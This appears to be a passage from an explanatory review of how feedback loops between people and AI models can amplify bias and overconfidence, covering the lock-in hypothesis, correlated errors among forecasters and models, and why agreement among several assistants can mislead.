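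The experiment also included a human-only chain. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, and the people who then saw their answers showed no significant increase in bias. Part of the difference came from how people regarded the source. When the source disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if it was the AI and 11% if it was another person. These rates were 32% when the researchers labeled human answers as an AI's and 17% when they labeled the AI's answers as a person's.

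People adopted much less of an algorithm's bias in another task. They estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and the algorithm overstated the figure by 25 percentage points. After 30 trials with it, their own estimates had risen by only about 2 points. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, people's bias reached 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's. An accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. People also underestimated how much the biased algorithm influenced them.

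These results concern bias in judgments, which differs from overconfidence because someone could say "more sad" too often while being appropriately unsure of those answers. The network also learned only from the first group's answers and had no post-training, so w was effectively 1. The researchers did not train a second network on the later participants' answers, and they leave open how long the bias lasts. The experiment therefore shows that one step of a loop can amplify a bias, but not that the bias would keep growing over several rounds.

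### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that feedback between people and AI could fix false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number:

1. Each person takes a new, noisy measurement in every round.
2. The AI combines the beliefs of all the people and broadcasts the result.
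3. Each person adds the AI's belief to their own measurements, as if it were independent evidence.

But the AI's belief already contains that person's earlier belief, so people count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated certainty and sends it back. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

When this quantity is at most 1, everyone's beliefs eventually reach the truth. Above 1, the group locks in to a false value, becoming so certain of it that further measurements can't correct it. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. In a simulation at exactly 1, beliefs still moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

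This product resembles the loop gain, but it grows with the number of people because the AI adds up their evidence. In the linear model above, the next language model learns from an average of public text, so doubling the number of writers doesn't change the loop gain. If the AI's trust in each person were 1/(N − 1), the number of people would cancel out here too, and the product would be λ₂.

Both descriptions probably fit language models in part. Averaging seems closer for general tone, since a model trained on a thousand pages that use "probably" learns to write "probably" rather than "certainly". For a particular claim, repetition may act more like extra evidence. A model could become more confident in a false date because it appears on a thousand pages, even if every page copied it from one source. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for specific false claims than for confidence in general.

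Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, different opinions on a controversial topic from Reddit. Another copy acted as an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 agents then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents were language models told how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence that could correct them. The topics were also matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, so the simulation could not show whether confidence matched accuracy.

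The closest evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Researchers measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as one would expect if newer models had learned from earlier users and influenced later ones. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

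The updates changed many things besides the training data, and different people may have used the models afterwards. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They also measured which ideas people wrote about, not how confident people were in those ideas, so the results provide little evidence about overconfidence.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose another model with a threshold, in which human ability and the quality of data decline together once reliance on AI passes a certain level. They offer it as a conceptual framework and did not fit it to data, and confidence is not one of its variables.

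### Counting one piece of evidence many times

A language model can make the same double-counting error within a single conversation. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to estimate probabilities from short reports. Each report stated whether it contained a new observation or repeated an old one. They then added eight reports that repeated the same observation, each quoting the model's previous estimate.

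These repetitions added no evidence, so the estimate should have stayed the same. With ordinary training, it moved by about 1 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a confidence of 70% to 86% or lower it to 46%. Additional training to ignore repetitions reduced the movement by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations.

The researchers also simulated a simple loop in which people repeated a model's reports more often when the model was more confident. The gain therefore depends on the level of confidence, unlike in the linear model. The additional training reduced the resulting errors by 65–91%, but it would be harder to apply to web text because copied claims there are seldom labeled as copies.

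### Why errors from a shared source don't cancel

A population can be collectively overconfident without any loop, if many people rely on the same model. Suppose that n people estimate a quantity. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 100 independent people, the variance of the average is 0.01σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.307σ², about 31 times as large. Those 100 people are then equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more barely reduces the variance, which can't fall below 0.3σ².

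| Number of people | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

People's errors can reach a correlation of 0.3 even if nobody copies a model blindly. Suppose that a model is as accurate as one person, that the model's and people's initial errors are all independent, and that everyone gives the model's estimate 40% weight and their own 60%. Each person's error variance falls from σ² to 0.52σ², so everyone is more accurate individually. But their errors now have a correlation of 0.31, and the error variance of the average of 100 people's estimates rises from 0.01σ² to 0.16σ². That average would be no worse than before only if the model's error variance were at most 4% of a person's original error variance.

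*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made individuals' forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The harm arises when someone treats agreement among such forecasts as independent confirmation. A reader who finds 100 similar estimates and assumes their errors are independent will expect the average to be off by about 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single estimate's error. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be off by about 0.55σ. The reader would then be far too confident even if every author were well calibrated.

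Groups of people can produce the same effect without AI. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) on how social influence can make people's opinions more alike and raise their confidence without improving their accuracy. A popular model could have a similar influence on people who never see one another's answers.

### How similar the models' errors are

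Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 Spiro gives. All three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

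Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured every error against the outcome, which was either 0 or 1, so some of the correlation comes from luck that no forecaster could have predicted. For example, if two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although neither made a mistake.

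Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. After allowing for the community's movement towards the correct outcome, he found that its forecasts had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%), which is consistent with no influence. But the test covered only the first few months of ChatGPT, when fewer people used it, and relied on forecasts from models that did not exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow them.

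Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across topics already resembled the models' errors (r = 0.87). The correlation covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with models learning some of their errors from human text. If they do, a person who consults a model to check a common misconception may find it confirmed.

### When several assistants agree

A careful user might ask three assistants the same question and trust the answer if they agree. If each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right

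0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. A user who wrongly assumes independence would be overconfident by more than 18 points, even if each assistant stated exactly 80% confidence.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. Independent advisers should disagree quite often. In a panel of 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority will almost always be right. Too little disagreement can therefore be a sign that advisers share their errors, after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability. The paper also cites experiments in which people often treated correlated evidence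 as independent.

People seem to find agreement between AIs persuasive. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which small panels of AIs helped people make more accurate decisions than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. Strong agreement within a panel led people to rely too much on the panel, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. An interface that shows several assistants' answers could therefore make users better or worse calibrated, depending on how independent the assistants are and whether users can see when the assistants disagree.
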